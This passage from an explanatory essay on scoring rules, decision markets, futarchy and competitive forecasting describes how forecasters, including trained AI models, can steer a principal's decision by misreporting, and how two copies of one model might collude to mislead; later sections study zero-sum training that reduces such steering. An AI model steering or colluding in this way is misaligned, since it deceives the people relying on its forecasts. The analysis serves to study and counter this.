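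Effects that are hard to measure are a bigger problem. If the shopkeeper cares about the next ten years but pays for first-year profit, the expert will favour a site that does well quickly. The shopkeeper can't prevent this by asking for forecasts of both sites and then choosing between them, because the expert can understate the slower site's prospects without risk of being caught. Hudson has two or more experts compete, so the reward doesn't need to account for the value of outcomes and symmetric rules become usable again.

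Shares also give the expert a reason to exaggerate if anyone other than the shopkeeper reacts to the forecast. Suppose a bank reads it and lends more to a promising shop, so that each extra point in the forecast raises the true chance by a quarter of a point. With G(q) = q², the earlier condition for the best report makes the forecast too high by a quarter of its value. A published forecast of 50% is then 12.5 points too high, whereas it would be accurate under the ordinary Brier score. The shopkeeper can avoid this by keeping the forecast private.

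An expert may also prefer one site for personal reasons, for example because a friend owns it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies rewards for experts with a stake in the decision.

The principal must also decide how large a share to offer. Suppose the expert knows that one site has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%, but not which is which, and could find out by spending £500 on a study. The study would raise the recommended site's chance of success from 37.5% to 50%. If success is worth £100,000, the study is worth £12,500 to the shopkeeper, but an expert with a fixed share of the project will pay for it only if that share is more than 4%.

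In a pure forecasting task, a payment with no curvature gives the expert no reason to do research. Here a fixed share gives the expert a reason to do research because the results can change the decision, but no reason to pay for research that would only make the forecast more precise.

A shopkeeper who knew the cost of the study could offer just over 4%. In practice, the principal often doesn't know what the expert could find out or how much it would cost. For such cases, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* looks for the payment scheme that minimizes the principal's worst possible shortfall from the best result achievable with full knowledge of the experts' information and costs.

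## Decision markets

When several people know something about the options, the principal can replace the single expert with a market. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such *decision markets* in 1999, and soon used the name *futarchy* for government by them. Under futarchy, voters would choose the goals, and market prices would determine which policies to adopt.

### From conditional prices to a decision

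*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a project manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The manager opens a market for each developer, in which the price is the probability that the developer will finish on time if hired. Traders can change both prices until a deadline. The manager then hires the developer with the higher price and cancels every trade in the other market. She settles the remaining trades when the project ends.

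Hanson's slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, show how to build such a price from simple contracts. One contract pays $1 if the manager hires A. Another pays $1 if she hires A and A finishes on time. If traders swap 0.8 of the first contract for one of the second, they put A's chance of finishing on time at 80%. If the manager hires B, both contracts are worthless, so no one gains or loses from the swap.

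### Why traders push up the worse option

A bonus for success ensures that a single expert gives their best recommendation, but this bonus cancels out in a market scoring rule. Each trader is paid only for improving an option's price, and only if the manager chooses that option. Traders therefore want the manager to choose the option whose price they have improved most, even if another option is better.

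In an example by Othman and Sandholm, a manager hires whichever of two candidates has the higher market price. The true chances of success are 80% for A and 75% for B, but the prices are 80% and 20%. A trader who honestly raises B's price to 75% earns nothing, because the manager hires A and cancels the trade. If the trader raises B's price to just over 80%, the manager hires B and the trade stands.

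To calculate the gain, suppose traders buy shares that pay 1 if B finishes on time, and the price rises evenly from 0 to 1 as they buy one share. Moving the price from 0.2 to 0.8 takes 0.6 of a share, at an average price of 0.5. Once the manager has hired B, a share is worth 0.75, so the trader gains 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. (This market pays half the Brier score. The full score would pay 0.30.)

Later traders who know the truth will not correct the price. If one of them lowered B's price to 75%, the manager would hire A and cancel that trade too. They can profitably lower it only to just above 80%, which leaves B in front. They could get A hired by raising A's price above B's, but they would lose a little by exaggerating A's chances.

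Traders can also lie by underpricing an option, but this is riskier. Suppose the prices are 60% for A and 80% for B, and a trader knows that the true chances are 70% and 80%. Correcting only A's price earns the trader nothing, because the manager still hires B. If the trader also lowers B's price to 69%, the manager hires A and the trader gains 0.01 under the Brier score. But anyone who trades afterwards can raise B's price back to 80%, get B hired and gain 0.012, which the first trader loses. Underpricing an option is therefore safe only for the last trader, whereas an overpriced option stays overpriced.

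Othman and Sandholm proved that when the action with the highest price is chosen, no scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for every trader. Suppose action A's price is correct at q and action B's price is much lower. If B's true chance of success were also q, raising its price to q would be profitable on average under any strictly proper rule. If the score changes smoothly, the same move is still profitable on average when B's true chance is slightly below q. A trader can then profit by raising B's price just above A's, while an honest trader earns nothing.

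The manager could also pay each trader a separate bonus whenever the project finishes on time, but no fixed bonus is large enough for every case. In the first example, the bonus would have to exceed 6 under the Brier score, because hiring B lowers the trader's chance of receiving it by only 5 percentage points, while the overpricing earns 0.30. If B's true chance were 79%, the bonus would have to exceed 34.

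Othman and Sandholm also constructed pricing rules that limit the damage. Pushing up a price is profitable only if the option's true chance is higher than the average price the trader pays. Under the Brier score, a trader who moves B from 20% to 80% pays an average price of 50%, so any developer with more than an even chance could displace A. The average would be much higher if traders had to buy most of their shares near the top of that range.

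The exponential rule that reduces errors in published forecasts has this property. With K = 25, the average price between 20% and 80% is about 76%, so nobody would profit from overpricing a developer with a 75% chance. However, its payments are as uneven here as for published forecasts, so traders have almost no reason to correct low prices.

### Choosing at random and scaling the payment

Chen, Kash and colleagues remove the incentive completely by having the manager choose partly at random. After the market closes, she assigns a probability d(a), which must be above zero, to each developer a and draws one developer according to these probabilities. She then pays each trader the usual improvement in score for the drawn developer, divided by that developer's d(a).

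Suppose a trader moves each price from s(a) to p(a), and the true chances are q(a). The trader's expected payment is

Σ d(a) · [S(p(a), q(a)) − S(s(a), q(a))] / d(a)
= Σ [S(p(a), q(a)) − S(s(a), q(a))],

where the sum runs over the developers. The probabilities d(a) cancel, so traders gain nothing by influencing the choice. If S is strictly proper, each term is largest when p(a) = q(a), and the trader does best to give an honest price for every developer. In the first example, raising B's price to 80% still earns 0.30 on average, but an honest 75% now earns 0.3025.

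Chen and colleagues compare the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to count, students neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of selection and dividing the selected question's mark by its chance of selection.

Every action must have some chance of being taken. As with a single expert, no payment can make honesty strictly best for an action that the manager is certain to reject, because there would be no outcome to compare with the forecast.

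The proof covers each trade separately, as in an ordinary prediction market, so someone who trades more than once might still mislead the others with a false price and profit later by correcting it.

### The cost of a one per cent chance

If the manager hires the inferior developer only 1% of the time, she has to multiply the payments in that developer's market by 100. Suppose each unit of the Brier score is worth £100, and a trader honestly raises B's price from 20% to 75%.

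| Result | Probability | Payment for this trade |
|---|---|---|
| Manager hires A | 99% | £0 |
| Manager hires B, who finishes on time | 0.75% | £5,775 |
| Manager hires B, who finishes late | 0.25% | −£5,225 |

The average payment is £30.25, the same as in an ordinary prediction market. But the manager has to make sure that the trader can pay a possible loss of £5,225, and a trader who dislikes risk may well not take part.

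The most the manager might have to pay also grows without limit as the probability of hiring B approaches zero, although her average payment for accurate prices stays the same. If B's price starts at 50%, an ordinary market costs her at most £25. She might have to pay £2,500 if the chance of hiring B is 1%, and £25,000 if it is 0.1%.

Chen, Kash and colleagues suggest that a manager with a fixed budget should calculate the largest unscaled payment that could be owed for each option at the final prices. Each option's minimum probability is that payment divided by the budget, and the best option gets any probability left over. Suppose both prices start at 50%, and A's ends at 80% and B's at 75%. The largest payments are then £21 for A and £18.75 for B. With a budget of £500, the manager must hire B with a probability of at least 3.75% and can hire A with the remaining 96.25%.

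This gets much harder with many options. If there were nineteen developers like B, they would need 71.25% of the probability between them, leaving 28.75% for A. The manager would need a budget of £7,125 to hire A 95% of the time.

The expected loss from taking a worse action can be small compared with the payments. If finishing on time is worth £100,000, a 1% chance of hiring B instead of A costs the manager only £50 on average. The expected harm would be far greater if one of the options were dangerous, and a hospital could hardly give patients a treatment it expected to harm them to give traders an incentive to report honestly.

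### Keeping the promise to choose at random

If the draw picks B, the manager has a strong reason to hire A anyway. Doing so gains her five percentage points, worth £5,000. She also owes only about £9 in A's market, instead of the hundredfold payments in B's, which average £625 if both prices are accurate. Traders who expect this will stop believing that she might hire B, and will again have a reason to steer her choice. Chen, Kash and colleagues concede that random hiring "is simply not credible behavior" for a manager who prefers faster developers.

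The manager can wait for the final prices before choosing the probability of each action, which makes her promise somewhat easier to keep than it looks. Chen and colleagues show that traders don't need to know these probabilities in advance, as long as they believe that every action could be chosen and that she will scale the payments correctly.

Traders can't easily check this belief against the manager's record, because an honest manager who takes an inferior action 1% of the time may well take none in 100 decisions. Traders would get better evidence from a public draw run by someone who can enforce the result.

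Committing to choose at random should be easier for software that already tries actions at random to learn. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulate learning agents that each hold part of the information needed for a decision. The agents report probabilities and learn from strictly proper decision scores.

### Trading contracts instead of reporting probabilities

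Most people find it easier to buy and sell contracts than to report probabilities for a score. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, designed contracts with the same expected payments as the scaled scores. Each contract names an action and an outcome, and pays 1/d if the principal takes that action and that outcome occurs, and nothing otherwise. If the principal takes the action with probability d, and the outcome then has probability q, the contract is worth d × q × 1/d = q on average, so its price is still a probability. Traders pay in advance and get no refund if the principal takes another action.

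These contracts limit the traders' losses but increase the principal's. In Wang and Pfeiffer's example, all prices start at 50%. A trader buys two contracts on success under one action, which has, say, a 1% chance of being taken. This purchase raises the market's estimate of success under that action to 88%. The trader also buys one contract on failure under the other action, which lowers the estimate of success there to 27%. With Wang and Pfeiffer's logarithmic pricing rule, the three contracts cost 2.05 in total.

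| Worst possible loss | Scaled scores | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | 143 | 2.05 |
| Principal | 57 | 198 |

Traders can buy any number of contracts on an unlikely action, so no deposit fixed in advance is certain to cover the principal's losses. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk. An insurer would collect a small premium and pay out if the draw selected the unlikely action. This insurance would not affect the forecasts.

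### Organizations that follow market prices

The main users of decision markets today are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members hold tradable tokens and whose software controls their funds. In October 2026, Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* counted 22 DAOs that governed a total of $50.5 million through such markets.

Many of the organizations that use decision markets run them on MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain. When someone makes a proposal, such as spending part of the treasury, people trade the organization's token in two markets. Trades in the "pass" market count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the "fail" market count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's average price is higher in the "pass" market by a set margin, which is 3% in the version that Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes.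 Averaging the price over time makes it harder to get a proposal passed with a last-minute purchase. According to Alea Research, each organization can set its own margin, trading period and minimum liquidity. MetaDAO also uses these markets to govern itself, including its treasury.

The threshold makes these markets suitable only for large decisions. Blockworks gives the example of changing an organization's mascot, which traders would not expect to affect the token's price. A proposal that would raise the token's value by 2% should also fail under a 3% threshold.

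Trading volumes were small in the early years. Galaxy's earlier report, *The State of Onchain Futarchy*, put the total at $2.26 million since May 2024. One organization, Sanctum, attracted 1,648 participants over four proposals, though some may have hoped for free tokens. By comparison, Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* reports about $9.2 million of trading in MetaDAO's own token around its 2026 listing on the Korean exchange Upbit.

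MetaDAO's pass rule is deterministic, and trades in the losing market don't count, so Chen and colleagues' guarantee of honest prices doesn't apply. Traders may also profit from the decision itself. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a forum analysis based on invented examples, considers a proposer who would receive a payment from the treasury if the proposal passed. The proposer can overpay for tokens in the "pass" market and still profit, as long as the loss is smaller than the payment. Other traders can profit by selling to the proposer, but they may not own enough tokens, or be willing to risk enough money, to bring the price back down.

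One reply to the analysis argues that a successful raid on the treasury would make people expect more raids, so the token would lose far more value than the amount taken, and holders would be keener to sell in the "pass" market. The analysis recommends that trusted reviewers screen proposals, but notes that reviewers could approve harmful proposals of their own.

### What a conditional price reveals

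Even with honest traders, the difference between conditional prices may not match the effect of an action. Suppose a company is either healthy or in trouble, and only the board knows which. Its shares would be worth 100 if it is healthy and 60 if it is in trouble, and replacing the chief executive would add 5 in either case. If the board replaces the chief executive only when the company is in trouble, the correct conditional prices are 65 with a replacement and 100 without one. An outsider who compared these prices would wrongly conclude that the replacement lowers the value of the shares by 35.

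Hanson's 2002 slides list this criticism as "decision selection bias", and *Prediction Markets are Confounded* argued against futarchy on these grounds in 2015. The blogger Dynomight raised it in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, comparing conditional markets to observational studies. In such studies, for example, people with high vitamin D levels have lower death rates, partly because they tend to be richer and thinner.

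Hanson replies that the bias arises only when the decision uses information that the prices don't contain. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends letting insiders trade, announcing the exact time of the decision, and having the market determine the decision directly. He gives an example in which the bias makes the market favour keeping a chief executive who should go, but describes it as a worst case and argues that such reversals are rare.

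Dynomight (2025) argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the bias remains even when prices determine the decision. Suppose people trade on two coins, and the organizer will flip whichever has the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. If traders expect to learn which is true before the market closes, a contract on B is worth almost $1, because if B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organizer will flip A, and the buyer will get a refund.

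*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that Bolton Bailey tried this on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, and traders pushed coin B to about 90%. It also describes a more favourable experiment, in which traders used a decision market to choose moves in a rock-paper-scissors match. They won 4–3, but this is weak evidence, since random play would win such a match half the time.

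In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson points out that coin B's price was misleading only before the organizer revealed the coin's type. The prices were correct by the time the market closed. The bias occurs only when new information arrives after traders set a price and the decision then uses that information.

Dynomight's second version of the game makes the closing price misleading too. Each day, the market has a 1-in-30 chance of closing at once, and the organizer has an equal chance of revealing coin B's type. A contract on B counts unless the organizer first reveals that B always lands tails. The probability that it counts is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, so its fair price is 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. If the market closes first, the organizer flips B, although A is more likely to land heads. The difference is only one percentage point here, but by the same calculation B would still be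 priced above A if it had a 43% chance of always landing heads.

Hanson's remedy is to open a market just before each possible decision and include an option to wait. No information can then arrive between the price and the decision. If the organizer can wait until B's type is known, waiting gives an 83.6% chance of heads, because the organizer flips B if it always lands heads and A otherwise. The market should therefore favour waiting over either coin.

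In many organizations, however, the information comes from the trading itself. Dynomight notes that a high closing price suggests other traders know something good about an option, so people may bid more for it than they think it is worth. A commenter replies that this works only for bids that don't cause the option to win, since someone whose bid gets a bad option chosen will lose money. If so, a market might choose the best option even if the prices of the others are wrong. Dynomight asks for a proof, and neither side has given general conditions under which the ranking is reliable.

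People who write proposals can exploit the bias. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* gives the example of a $600,000 publicity campaign that has a 20% chance of including a valuable partner. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the partner and $100,000 without, so on average it loses $280,000. If traders learn about the partner before the market closes, the campaign is more likely to pass when the partner has agreed, which raises its price in the "pass" market. The proposer therefore has a reason to leave such details open when trading starts. The organization can prevent this by refusing to open a market until the details are settled.

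Dynomight also proves that no payment formula solves the problem if the organizer always cancels bets on options below a threshold. Two people who agree about everything that happens when the bets count would pay the same price, even if they disagree about what would happen otherwise. Chen and colleagues' theorem requires every action to have some chance of being chosen for a similar reason.

Their scaled payments also remove the selection bias. Suppose the organizer reveals coin B's type, then flips the coin with the higher price 99% of the time and the other coin 1% of the time. Someone who paid 90 cents for a contract on B gains 10 cents on average if B always lands heads. If B always lands tails, the organizer rarely flips it but multiplies the loss by 100 after doing so, so the buyer loses 90 cents on average. Overall, the buyer expects to lose 31 cents, and the fair price is 59 cents.

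Hanson looks for less harmful ways to randomize. For example, he suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, since keeping things as they are is usually safer than making an unwanted change. But if half of all proposals fail anyway, only one rejection in 21 is random, and the price conditional on rejection still mostly reflects ordinary rejections. A reader of his post asked whether the bets should count only when the decision is random.

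In another of Hanson's suggestions, the principal rolls two dice and, if both show one, tosses a coin to decide. Bets count only when the coin decides, so the prices reflect the effects of the policy, and the principal can use them freely the other 35 times out of 36. But anyone who would profit from a particular decision can manipulate the price and risk losing money on it only once in 36 times. The principal therefore has to multiply the bets by 36 to make manipulation as expensive as it would be if every bet counted.

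## Subtracting the difficulty of the question from the score

A forecaster gains by influencing an event or a decision because the expected score falls as the question's entropy rises, and more predictable questions have less entropy. If the reward depended only on the divergence between the forecast and the true probabilities, accurate forecasts would earn the same on easy and hard questions. The principal doesn't know the entropy, but she can cancel it by estimating it from several outcomes of the same kind or by subtracting the score of a rival who answered the same question.

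### Why a better formula is not enough

Essentially no ordinary scoring rule guarantees accurate forecasts if the principal might use any decision procedure. To prove this, Boeken and colleagues compare an action whose result is easy to forecast with one whose result is hard to forecast. Even a slightly false forecast for the easy action scores higher on average than an honest forecast for the hard one. If the principal takes the easy action only when she receives exactly that false forecast, the forecaster does best to send it.

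Choosing partly at random doesn't solve this. In an example based on theirs, a new shop has a 50% chance of making a profit at site A and a 25% chance at site B. A third of the time, the shopkeeper tosses a coin to choose the site. Otherwise she opens at B if the forecast is at most 40% for A and at least 40% for B, and at A if not. Honest forecasts have an expected Brier score of −0.240, but falsely reporting 40% for both sites raises this to −0.218. Dividing each payment by the probability of choosing that site, as some decision markets do, would make honesty optimal, but only because the shopkeeper might open at either site whatever the forecasts.

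### Estimating the divergence from repeated outcomes

Boeken and colleagues propose rewarding the forecaster with the negative of the *performative divergence*, which measures how far the forecast is from the probabilities after it has had its effect. For the Brier score, the divergence is (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the event's probability after publication.

The principal can't calculate this from one outcome. For a fixed report, the expected value of any payment based on one outcome is a straight line in q, and (p − q)² is a curve. Two outcomes are enough. Suppose two independent events both have probability q, and the forecaster reports p for both. Then the product

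(p − y₁)(p − y₂)

has an expected value of (p − q)², because each factor is p − q on average.

With n events, the principal can average this product over all pairs. The result is the formula that Boeken and colleagues give for the Brier score:

(p − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1),

where m is the share of the events that happened. The first term is the squared distance between the forecast and the observed frequency. Chance moves the observed frequency away from q, which adds q(1 − q)/n to this term on average. The second term has exactly that expected value, so subtracting it leaves (p − q)².

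Suppose the forecast is 90% and 7 of 10 events happen. The squared distance is 0.04 and the correction is 0.21/9, or about 0.023, so the estimated divergence is about 0.017. The principal gets the same figure by subtracting an estimate of the entropy, 0.233, from the average Brier loss, 0.25.

Without the correction, the forecaster would still have a small incentive to prefer easy questions. With ten events, an honest forecaster would lose 0.025 on average if each event had a 50% chance and 0.009 if each had a 90% chance. The difference of 0.016 is a tenth of the difference under the ordinary Brier score.

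The estimate can be negative. If 9 of the 10 events happen, it is −0.01, and the principal has to pay the forecaster 0.01. If she rounded negative estimates up to zero, the forecaster would not always do best by reporting honestly. With pairs of events, for example, a forecaster who believed each event had a 90% chance would do best to report 98.8%.

Boeken and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data, using the partly random decision rule described above and between 2 and 46 outcomes. They compared accurate forecasts with forecasts that were 20 points too high for both sites. The corrected estimate was right on average. The uncorrected version and a payment divided by estimated choice probabilities were both biased in small samples. The simulation confirms the algebra, but the researchers fixed the forecasts in advance, so it doesn't test how forecasters respond to the payment.

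If the principal takes different actions in different cases, she applies the formula to each action separately and weights each result by how often she took that action. She needs at least two outcomes for each action. A similar formula, based on the distances between outcomes, works for quantities such as temperature or profit.

### Accuracy without a reason to choose well

Divergence pay works for published forecasts as well as for advice. In the crowdfunding example with a = 0.25, the average penalty is zero for a forecast of 60% and 0.0014 for a forecast of 65%, so the forecaster reports 60%.

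If no forecast is accurate, the least inaccurate one scores best. For the school that tutors students with a forecast below 60%, that is a forecast of exactly 60%, which is 10 points too high. The Brier score instead rewards a forecast of 59%, which is 21 points too low. But the more accurate forecast is worse for the students, because at 60% the school provides no tutoring and only 50% of them graduate instead of 80%.

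An expert advising on a decision would also be indifferent to the result. Suppose a chain plans to open several similar shops in one of two towns, and each shop would have a 50% chance of making a profit in one town and a 25% chance in the other. An honest expert expects a score of zero. So does an expert who steers the chain to the worse town by understating the better town's chances, provided the forecast for the worse town is accurate.

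The chain can give the expert a reason to recommend the better town by adding a bonus, however small, for each profitable shop. An honest expert then expects the largest possible bonus and no penalty. Any other report either sends the chain to the worse town or includes a false forecast for the chosen one. With more than two outcomes, a small share of the profits has the same effect, and the expert still does best to report the whole distribution for the chosen town. Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit doesn't apply because it assumes that the payment depends on a single outcome.

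### Which questions come in comparable groups

The formula requires independent events that have the same probability and receive the same forecast. These can come from a hospital that gives many similar patients the same risk score, or from a website that publishes one forecast for a whole category of campaigns. Elections, bank runs and product launches usually don't meet these requirements.

The principal should define the groups before seeing the forecasts, because grouping events by forecast would reward the forecaster for giving the same forecast to events with different probabilities. Suppose one event has a 50% chance and another 90%, and the forecaster reports 70% for both. The product of the two errors is 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04 on average, so the forecaster earns 0.04. Accurate forecasts of 50% and 90%, each scored with other events of the same kind, would earn nothing.

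Divergence pay also changes the reward for research, because it rewards only research into what the events have in common. Suppose the local economy gives every new shop in a town either a 90% or a 10% chance, and both are equally likely. A forecaster who reports 50% without finding out which chance applies loses 0.16 on average by not knowing, as under the Brier score. But if each shop's chance depends separately on its own manager, a forecaster who reports 50% for every shop loses nothing on average, so studying the managers earns nothing.

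A forecaster who can control individual events could exploit the formula. With two events and a forecast of 50%, a forecaster who makes sure that exactly one happens gets an estimated divergence of −0.25 and so earns 0.25. With ten events and the same forecast, making sure that exactly five happen earns about 0.028. Divergence pay is therefore unsuitable for employees who can decide which of their own projects finish on time, at least when the projects are scored in small groups.

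### Competing forecasters

Hudson's method needs only one event but at least two forecasters. Each forecaster earns their own proper score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters and the Brier score, the one who reports p₁ expects to earn

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

Both forecasters face the same entropy, so it cancels. The payments always add up to zero, which makes this a *zero-sum* contest.

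Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A lone forecaster rewarded with the Brier score maximizes its expected reward by predicting exactly 70%, so these patients receive no extra care and 90% of them die.

Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care doesn't fix this, because the forecaster can make the better option look worse than it is, as with the two shop sites. If the forecaster claims that 95% of patients would die even with extra care, the hospital withholds it, and the forecaster's expected score rises from −0.16 to −0.09.

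In a zero-sum contest between two forecasters who both know the true risks, neither gains from the change in predictability, but the hospital can still make the wrong choice. If both claim that 95% would die with extra care, the hospital withholds it and both earn zero, the same as if both were honest. The hospital also needs a way of combining forecasts that gives a forecaster a reason to correct the lie.

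### Why the best action wins

In Hudson's solution, the principal believes the more favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. An earlier version of the paper calls this the *optimistic* decision rule. Here the hospital would use the lower forecast risk of death for each option.

The proof concerns *equilibria*, sets of reports in which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own. A forecaster who is honest about everything never expects to score below the rival, whatever the hospital does, so each can guarantee an expected payment of at least zero. Since the payments add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero in any equilibrium.

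Suppose both forecasters say that 95% of patients would die with extra care, when the true figure is 20%. If either one reported 20% instead, the hospital would believe the lower figure and provide the care, and that forecaster would gain 0.75², or about 0.56. The original reports are therefore not an equilibrium.

Now suppose both claim that only 10% would die without extra care, so the hospital withholds it. Either forecaster could switch to the true figure of 90% without affecting the decision, because the hospital would still believe the other's 10%. The one who switched would gain 0.64, so this isn't an equilibrium either.

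If only one forecaster tells either of these lies, that forecaster loses to the honest one. So in every equilibrium, the hospital provides extra care and both forecasters predict a 20% risk with that care. The same argument works for any number of actions and outcomes, and for two or more forecasters.

The forecasters have no strict reason to be honest about the rejected action, but they can't be far wrong about it. Suppose two shop sites have a 50% and a 45% chance of making a profit, and one expert reports 30% for the second site. The rival could report 51% for that site, and the shopkeeper would open there. The rival's squared error would be 0.0036 and the first expert's 0.0225, so the rival would score better. With the Brier score and a yes-or-no outcome, a forecast for a rejected action can't be off by more than the difference between that action's chance of success and the best action's.

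Hudson also proves that no other symmetric rule both guarantees the best action for every principal and makes honesty strictly best for whichever action the principal takes. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike. The principal can still add an amount to each forecaster's payment that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson's preprint omits the condition about strict honesty, which matters because a principal could otherwise change the payments for reports that nobody makes in equilibrium.

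### Other ways to combine forecasts

The optimistic rule is hard to follow when forecasters disagree. If one predicts that 20% of patients given a treatment will die and another predicts 95%, few hospitals would ignore the second. Hudson shows that with two forecasters, the principal can average the forecasts instead if she maximizes expected utility or her preferences satisfy a slightly weaker condition.

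Averaging can fail with three forecasters. Suppose a shop has a 90% chance of making a profit at one site and a 60% chance at another, but all three forecasters report 0% for the better site and 60% for the other. If one forecaster changes to 100% for the better site and 0% for the other, the averages are 33% and 40%, so the shopkeeper still opens at the worse site. No forecaster can correct the mistake alone, but two acting together could. Hudson proves that averaging works for any number of forecasters if no group can gain by changing its reports together. The principal can instead pick one forecaster at random and follow their advice. In equilibrium all the forecasters recommend the same action, so the decision isn't random.

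Choosing partly at random can make forecasters honest about more of the actions. Chen, Kash and colleagues' method for decision markets requires the principal to give every action some chance of being chosen, including disastrous ones. Under a zero-sum rule, the principal can restrict the draw to actions she finds acceptable, such as those within five percentage points of the best. If she uses the more favourable forecast for each action, Hudson proves under mild conditions that the forecasters are honest about every action she might draw. She also selects each action with the same probability as if she knew the truth. However, if an action has only a 1% chance of being selected, the expected penalty for lying about it is a hundredth of the usual one, unless the principal scales up the payment.

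With a different decision rule, the principal could get honest forecasts for every action without choosing at random. If the forecasters disagreed about any action, she would take one they disagreed about, and otherwise she would take the action that looked best. In theory they never disagree, so she always takes the best action. But small errors would cause disagreements in practice, and she might take a terrible action because two forecasts for it differed slightly.

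Forecasters could still influence how the principal carries out an action if its description is vague. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, so a forecaster could steer the diner towards a particular dish. More detailed descriptions prevent this but create many more options. The principal can handle a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking how things would turn out if she eventually chose from each half. She would need ten comparisons for 1,024 options.

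### Publishing one forecast and hiding the others

Hudson's longer account, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, extends the contest to public forecasts that affect the event. The principal decides in advance which forecaster's report to publish. The other forecasters see that report before submitting their own, which the principal keeps hidden until the outcome is known.

Suppose the published forecast is p and the event's true probability becomes f(p). A hidden rival does best to report f(p), so the published forecaster expects to earn

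−(p − f(p))².

This is minus the performative divergence, but here the principal needs only one event. The crowdfunding forecaster therefore publishes 60%, as under divergence pay.

In the bank-run example, accurate public forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all earn zero, so the newspaper's forecaster has no reason to help cause a run, but also no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* calls this a second-best solution because the equilibrium could still be disastrous for the principal.

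The forecasters must know before they report whose report will be public. If the principal picks the public report at random after they have all reported, a forecaster may gain by moving the event away from a rival's sealed forecast.

### Training models to compete

Hudson tested zero-sum training in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and the principal had randomly generated preferences. The principal was more likely to take actions with higher predicted utility, but took every action with some probability.

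Hudson trained the forecasting models with the logarithmic score. The gradient included the effect of each forecast on the principal's choice, so ordinary training directly rewarded steering. In one version of zero-sum training, each model competed against a frozen copy that made the same predictions. In another, the same model made two slightly different predictions, with different parts randomly switched off each time, a technique called *dropout*.

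Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the actions that the principal took. Accuracy across all actions improved at first and then fell sharply, at which point the principal's utility stopped rising. With both zero-sum methods, accuracy across all actions kept improving and the principal reached higher utility. Hudson attributes the decline under ordinary training to a feedback loop in which the gradient pushes the model to make poorly forecast actions less likely, which reduces the incentive to improve those forecasts.

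In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer the principal. Training against an identical copy reduced steering about as much as removing the effect on the choice from the gradient. This is expected mathematically, because when both forecasts are the same, the difference between their scores is zero for every action, so the gradient contains no reward for changing the choice. Dropout reduced steering faster than either method and led to higher accuracy and utility, though only its advantage over removing the effect from the gradient was statistically significant.

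The main results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score, trained the models on historical data first, or had the principal choose only among actions with above-median utility. But the simulation is very small and doesn't test the main theorem directly, because the theorem is about a principal who always takes the best-looking action. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* puts more weight on the proofs, because they apply to models that pursue a high score more deliberately than the models in the experiments.

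### Rivals who know different things

The proofs assume that all forecasters know the same probabilities. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* points out that a rival who knows nothing and always gives equal odds provides no protection, because subtracting that rival's score subtracts only a constant.

In the hospital example, suppose such a rival puts the risk of death at 50% with or without extra care, and the hospital averages the two forecasts. An honest forecaster expects to earn 0.09. A forecaster who reports 95% with extra care and 90% without it gets the hospital to withhold the care, and expects to earn 0.16. Misreporting therefore gains the forecaster 0.07, the same as it would without a rival.

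A better-informed rival reduces the incentive to steer, because a forecaster can expect to earn at most the rival's squared error for the chosen action. If the rival is always within ten percentage points of the truth, a forecaster can gain at most 0.01 by steering. The principal can also check the results for signs of unequal knowledge. If one forecaster consistently earns more than zero, the other probably knows less, and the guarantee of honesty no longer holds.

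Private information causes another problem, similar to the selection bias in decision markets. The hospital's choice of a treatment suggests that the other forecaster reported good news about it. Each forecaster therefore does best to report the risk of death given that the hospital chooses the treatment, which may differ from their honest estimate beforehand. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that would handle private information, and now doubts that one exists. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* conjectures that some rule would lead forecasters to the same well-informed beliefs if they reported publicly several times. This is hard to prove because a forecaster might mislead the others in an early round and gain from their mistakes later.

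### Copies, agreements and sabotage

Two copies of the same AI model have the same information, but each must also treat the other's report as fixed. If a copy reasons that the other will always report whatever it does, it expects a tie and a reward of zero no matter what it reports, so it has no reason to be honest. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* notes that the method works for copies that follow *causal decision theory*, which evaluates a choice only by what it causes. How to ensure that a model reasons this way is an open problem.

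Two forecasters can't both increase their scores by colluding, because the total is always zero. They could still collude if they both wanted a particular decision for other reasons. If both falsely report that 95% of patients would die with extra care, each scores zero, so neither loses anything by colluding. The hospital's protection is that either forecaster could gain 0.56 by breaking the agreement. That may be enough to make one of two rival companies break it, but two copies of one model might find it easier to keep.

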